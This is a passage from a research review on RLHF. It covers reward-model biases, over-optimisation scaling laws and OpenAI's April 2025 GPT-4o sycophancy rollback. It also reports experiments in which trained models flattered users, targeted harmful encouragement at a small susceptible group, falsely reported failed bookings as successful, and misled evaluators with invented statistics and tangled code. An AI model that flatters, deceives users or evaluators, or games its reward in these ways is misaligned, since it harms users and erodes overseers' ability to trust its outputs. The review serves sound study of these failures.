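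The results differ between the five features. The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it in the rewritten pairs too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. People therefore share the preference for lists. For jargon, people's preference was weaker in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. One likely reason is that technical words usually accompany expert content in ordinary answers, and the reward model learned to reward the words. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a language model, so they didn't measure how far the biases would reach a chatbot's users.

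### Opening words and familiar styles

A few words at the start of an answer can also change its score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers and scored them with five reward models, four of them near the top of a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it opened with this phrase. When the phrase was added to the correct answer, the reward models picked that answer over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for leaving out expressions of doubt.

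The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also changed the scores, by 2% to 28% depending on the reward model. The reward models scored text a little higher or lower when it resembled a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues found all of these biases in reward models but didn't examine the labels used to train them, so their results don't show whether people had the same preferences. They also didn't train a language model on the scores.

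A related bias concerns text that sounds familiar in general. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to believe what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, where people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. (This is a different team from the one that built the Community Alignment dataset.) They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer's wording was to a language model that had been trained only to predict text. They then fitted this formula:

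r(x, y) = true quality + α log π₀(y|x) + noise

Here α is the weight that people give to familiar wording. A value of 0 would mean no such bias, and the estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different language models. People's labels therefore contained the bias, but α may also include some real quality, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be the more predictable.

Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the result of training shows what the bias would do to a model's answers:

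π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, only the first part of the formula distinguishes them. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.04, so that the exponent is 3.5. If the original model told one joke twice as often as another that was equally funny, the trained model would tell it about 11 times as often, because 2^3.5 is about 11. The trained model would keep telling the same few jokes, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse. The published estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

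Zhang and colleagues derived this effect mathematically but did not train models with and without the bias. Other evidence suggests it is only part of the explanation. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. Among models that lose variety, some lose most of it while learning to imitate written answers, before any preference training.

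Users can recover some of the variety by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not be the important part, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

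### Measuring over-optimisation

All of these biases give a language model ways to raise its score without improving its answers. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how far training can go before real quality falls. The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of paid human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

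The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers described the curve in terms of how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They measured this by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers the trained model writes, and took its square root, d. The gold score follows one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

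best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to the α and β used above. Roughly, α describes how much real improvement early optimisation brings, and β how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

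Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Choosing the best of 16 answers would raise the gold score by 0.99, the best of about 1,400 by the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. These constants are invented, but the researchers tested the formula's shape at this scale. They proposed it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Two kinds of error produce the curve. Random error makes some answers score too high by luck. When it varies as much as quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real, but quality still rises. The later fall requires a second, worse kind of error, such as a pattern in the training data that stops holding. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps scoring them higher far beyond the point where extra length helps. The OpenAI researchers had seen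 optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

Above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not help. Larger reward models were also less prone to over-optimisation, but a larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

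The drift penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would, but didn't raise the score that the model could reach at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula gives some support for Meta's practice of collecting new labels for each version of Llama 2. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers didn't test.

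The main limitation is that the "true" quality was the score of another reward model, the gold model. If the InstructGPT labellers favoured long or confident answers, the gold model probably scored such answers highly too, and the experiment would count them as real improvements. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between people's labels and what they would want on reflection. The researchers acknowledge this and add that reward models may make similar errors, in which case a proxy would match a gold model better than it would match people.

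### What later experiments added

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

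OpenAI's researchers had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. Aouad and colleagues prove that the possible gain in quality is at most:

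σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving the model further from its starting point brings no more improvement and increases the risk of over-optimisation, so the developer should stop training sooner.

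To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose in line with the square root of log M. This relationship explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern held when they added realistic noise that flipped a third of the labels.

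With such slow growth, additional data would bring little improvement for its price. If p were 1, increasing a dataset from 142,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would raise the maximum gain by about 9%, and at Lambert's estimated price the extra comparisons cost about $7.2 million. The gain would rise more if p were smaller, and Meta also needed new comparisons to keep up with its changing model. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work, so their "true" quality is still a model's score, as it was in OpenAI's experiment.

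### Correcting for length without losing useful detail

Some readers want longer answers, and preferring them isn't always a mistake. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Developers benefit from knowing whether the extra words improve the answer, and Singhal and colleagues' attempts to limit length provide some evidence.

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. Most of the extra length had apparently added nothing. On RLCD, the original answers averaged only 59 tokens. Methods that kept answers to 72–82 tokens won 41–44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, whose answers averaged 94 tokens, so answers this short probably did benefit from more detail.

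Changing the data also produced mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on the Stack Exchange data, where the trained model's answers were 42% shorter than after ordinary RLHF and won 57% of the time. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Subtracting points for length sometimes stopped the reward from rising at all during training.

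Developers have since built reward models to resist length bias, and some now favour shorter answers. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older reward model from 2023 picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

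Fein and colleagues then tried a correction that doesn't require retraining. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then removed the component along that direction from every answer's list before the model scored it. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

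They also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. Four of the five then achieved a better length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction reduced average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any loss below five points, which is lenient because only about five points separate the top five models on that test.

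The same technique can remove useful information. When Fein and colleagues applied it to statements of confidence, one reward model became twice as good at matching high confidence to correct answers. In another, which had started out better, the correlation between confidence and correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer therefore has to test the correction on each reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models with added examples in which the losing answer had extra jargon, padding or another unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, because the original reward models had matched people's liking for lists and the new examples trained them to score lists lower. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4%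 to 32.5%.

Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In the experiments on direct training, it changed the balance between quality and distance from the original model, but quality still fell with too much training, perhaps more than without the correction. Other biases don't correspond to a single direction that a developer can remove. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that agreed with a user's mistake, they also lowered the scores of answers that agreed with a user who was right.

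## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, relays a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

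### From launch to withdrawal

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no users, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy.

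The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease, and it went with the numbers. Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began watching early use |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage |
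| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". Its A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a good A/B test result was weak evidence that the answers had improved in any way besides winning users' approval.

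### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory (information saved about a user).

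OpenAI was much surer of some parts of its explanation than of others.

| Part of the explanation | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' clicks | Stated as fact |
| Offline and A/B tests looked good | Stated as fact, without figures |
| Launch tests did not track sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Changes that looked beneficial separately caused sycophancy together | An "early assessment" that each may have contributed |
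| The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | A belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI gave no sycophancy rates for the old and new versions. It also didn't report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have directly measured how much the clicks contributed. The common claim that thumbs-up data caused the incident is plausible, but it is stronger than what OpenAI claimed.

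Changes that pass tests separately can fail together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 point above a flattering one. The new click signal favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points, and so does another change. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training can magnify even a lead that small, as it does with a slight preference for longer answers.

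### Nearly free, immediate and short-sighted

Developers have several reasons to train on users' clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this feedback costs the developer nothing, which could allow continuous training without paid labelling. Satisfied users also tend to use a product more, and user feedback can help a model adapt to individual needs.

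OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them each left one rating, the company would receive 5 million ratings a week, more than three times the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2. At the estimated Llama 2 price of $5.64 each, that many comparisons would cost about $28 million. Users also rate answers from the version now in use, so a developer doesn't have to commission new labels each time the model changes.

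However, a click contains less information than a comparison. It rates only one answer, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a more honest reply. It also records satisfaction at the moment of reading. Someone who asks whether to send an angry email to their manager may give a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic "yes" and regret sending the email the next morning, but the recorded rating stays positive. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

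### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments have since measured the gap between approval and good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half the chatbots endorsed what the person had done and half did not. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a single reply.

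| Outcome | Effect of sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9–15% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability and integrity (two of the experiments) | 6–9% higher |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions (the same two) | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Training a model on these participants' quality ratings would push it towards sycophantic replies, which made them less likely to apologise.

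Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism. Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to separate the effects of endorsement and criticism. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to flatter mildly or to flatter strongly, and with none of these instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with none of the instructions and 8.7% if told to flatter strongly.

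About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss public policy or get feedback on an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, the results suggest that users penalise firm disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Participants' finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

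Given a choice of chatbots, many people pick the agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

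People can often recognise strong sycophancy when asked about it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. A thumbs-up button collects only general approval, so developers who want this judgement have to ask for it separately.

### Paid labellers also reward agreement

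Hiring labellers doesn't remove the bias. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice:

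P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight labellers appear to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The labellers therefore rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, which is a problem when the user is wrong, because an answer can't be truthful and also agree with them.

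To test such cases, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one they prepared a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph in favour of the misconception. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the persuasive paragraph higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the persuasive paragraph, but on the hardest group of misconceptions the reverse was true 45% of the time.

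Crowdworkers made 1,330 choices between the falsehoods and the explained corrections. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was severe because each falsehood was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive, and the crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up. They also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes are better evidence that a persuasive argument can fool people than that people like being agreed with.

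*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers used a language model to judge how far each answer validated the user in three datasets of human preferences.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
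|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (paid labellers in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When users made a valid factual claim, so that agreement was appropriate, the more agreeable answer won more often in all three datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points more often in HH-RLHF, but it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

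Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This preference is about as strong as the one for longer answers, which RLHF turned into much longer replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the effect is weak, and that it counts against the simple explanation that labellers teach models to flatter. The Meta researchers didn't train any models on these labels, so they couldn't see how much the preference would grow with training.

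### When training amplifies the preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the problem worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the original model's answers endorse it. In the notation used earlier, the share after ideal training is:

p′ = p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that endorse the belief, and m₀ is the same average over those that correct it. Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

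If every endorsing answer scores 0.1 points higher than every correction, and β is 0.04, then m₁ is about 12 times m₀. A model that endorsed the false belief in 20% of its answers would then do so in 75%, and one that endorsed it in 1% would do so in about 11%. If corrections score 0.1 points higher instead, the share falls from 20% to 2%. Because e^(r/β) weights the highest scores heavily, a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can raise sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

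Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score endorsements of a user's view above corrections, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Because the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some subjects while reducing it on others, an average over all subjects could hide the increase.

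Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person has the misconception and an independent labeller may not share it. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky source of labels, because nearly all of them come from the person who asked the question. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, is consistent with this, though the three datasets differ in many other ways.

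### Learning which users to flatter

User feedback can also teach a model to behave differently with different people. Williams and colleagues showed this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist. In another it tried to book travel, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see.

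When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use when the user seemed to want encouragement. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who heard about an error tended to give a thumbs-down.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. A model that treated all users alike would average −0.96 and learn to avoid it, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn +1 from both by giving each a different reply. In this experiment, the model could tell them apart by the users' background descriptions, and the result held when those descriptions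 didn't mention gullibility.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test prompts didn't resemble those users' messages. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the outright lies but led the model to talk users out of booking at all.

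Language models produced all of this feedback, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would reward. They concede that another of their settings, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits a small group of users, but it doesn't estimate how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that even a very small number would be enough. They also note that paid labelling is usually safer in this respect, because the model normally has no information about the labeller and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

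### Sycophancy that doesn't come from preference labels

Language models may also pick up sycophancy before preference training, from conversations on the internet or written examples of helpful answers. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, which suggests that it began in these earlier stages. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

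These findings fit the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which training can increase a behaviour only if the original model already shows it. Earlier training produces some sycophantic answers, and preference training makes them more or less common. Sycophancy before RLHF is therefore not evidence that the labels are harmless. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, which didn't happen.

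Earlier training is also a poor explanation for the GPT-4o incident itself, because OpenAI traced the sudden change to the combination of adjustments in the update. But one of those adjustments was fresher data, so OpenAI's accounts don't rule out that something other than reward signals contributed.

Memory may also contribute to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement from a chatbot. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect. The users and profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory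 can make sycophancy worse. The models were not retrained for this test, so better preference labels alone might not remove the effect.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers' impressions and, for some updates, invite volunteers to try the model first. In its first account, it had promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. This addresses the main flaw in thumbs-up data, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and is harder to connect to a particular answer.

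Researchers have also proposed changes to the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on endorsing a false belief that would stop training from making sycophancy more common. In the example above, where endorsements scored 0.1 points too high, the penalty is 0.1. To apply it, a developer would need software that reliably detects both the false belief and the endorsement. The researchers haven't tried the penalty in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler change, adding a request for truthfulness to each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored the answers. The answers it then ranked highest were less sycophantic.

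There is no single sycophancy rate by which to judge progress, because the tests measure different behaviour.

| Study | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues (2023) | Admitting to a mistake when the user asks "Are you sure?" | From 42% (GPT-4) to 98% (Claude 1.3) |
| Cheng and colleagues (2026) | Siding with a user whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong | 51% on average across 11 models |
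| Naveed and Fain (2026) | Giving accurate answers while the user argues for a wrong one | 59.6% for GPT-5.4-mini by default |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) | Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction | From 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models |

The last range is the most informative about recent models, which in that study included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Some Claude models had rates close to zero, so current training methods don't inevitably produce a high rate. The language model that graded the answers agreed with the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test cases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a language model to rate chatbots for flattery and agreement, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

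In the Meta test, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. In the human preference data, the preference for validating answers was also stronger when the user seemed unreceptive. A model trained on the approval of such users is therefore likely to correct users least when they are unwilling to question themselves.

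## Does human feedback teach models to mislead their evaluators? A disputed experiment

Labellers who try to judge accurately are harder to please than users who reward flattery and may not care whether an answer is right. But a model can still win the labellers' approval either by being correct or by making its mistakes hard to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary RLHF teaches models to make their mistakes harder to spot, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A year later, on the same conference's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code may explain much of the result.

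### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of an answer, which they call rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Where it came from in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whether the answer is correct | A reference answer or a full set of software tests |
| Human reward | Whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct | Paid evaluators |
| Training reward | A cheap prediction of the person's verdict | A reward model or two simple software tests |

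Training raises only the last of these directly. A developer can often spot ordinary over-optimisation by reading a few bad answers. Wen and colleagues looked for something harder to notice, a rise in people's approval without a rise in correctness. They call it "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately induce by prompting or training a model. The later dispute is largely about whether the effect in their own experiment was unintended.

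### Two tasks and 45 evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

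Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, trained each to imitate written examples, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three training rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging answers and arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 public votes on Chatbot Arena.
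- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward therefore contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues chose its two-test rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched people's verdicts nearly as well as people matched each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. It is a reasonable imitation of a hurried programmer, but the programming result comes from training a model on that imitation rather than on people's recorded preferences.

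Human evaluators judged the finished models. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who were often wrong or agreed blindly with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 engineering and computer science students. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test inputs. For each task, they judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each one.

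### More approval, but no more correct answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while approval rose in all of them.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
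| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The last row is the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators became less accurate than chance. They also seem to have become more suspicious of correct answers. If half the model's answers were correct throughout, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in evaluators' errors imply that approval of correct answers fell by about 10 points. Training had made the model's arguments more persuasive when they were wrong and had also made correct ones harder to recognize.

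The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result. Reduced effort didn't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540).

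Evaluators' comments suggest how the answers fooled them. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending A and finish by defending B. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and supported the wrong answer with invented statistics or selected quotations. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

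In a control experiment on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on the true reward. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The main result therefore depended on a flaw in the training reward, not just on reinforcement learning. The re-examination concerned how ordinary that flaw was.

### What the models couldn't see

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment, so they first reran its published code. With the general reward model, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published version of the model had answered B in 88.5% of cases. They looked for the cause and found three problems.

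The code cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86–88% of cases as unanswerable. A model that got all the answerable questions right and guessed on the others would be correct about 57% of the time. Training therefore had little room to improve correctness, whatever the reward.

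During reinforcement learning, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. Without the story, they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it could learn to score convincing arguments highly but could not check whether they were true.

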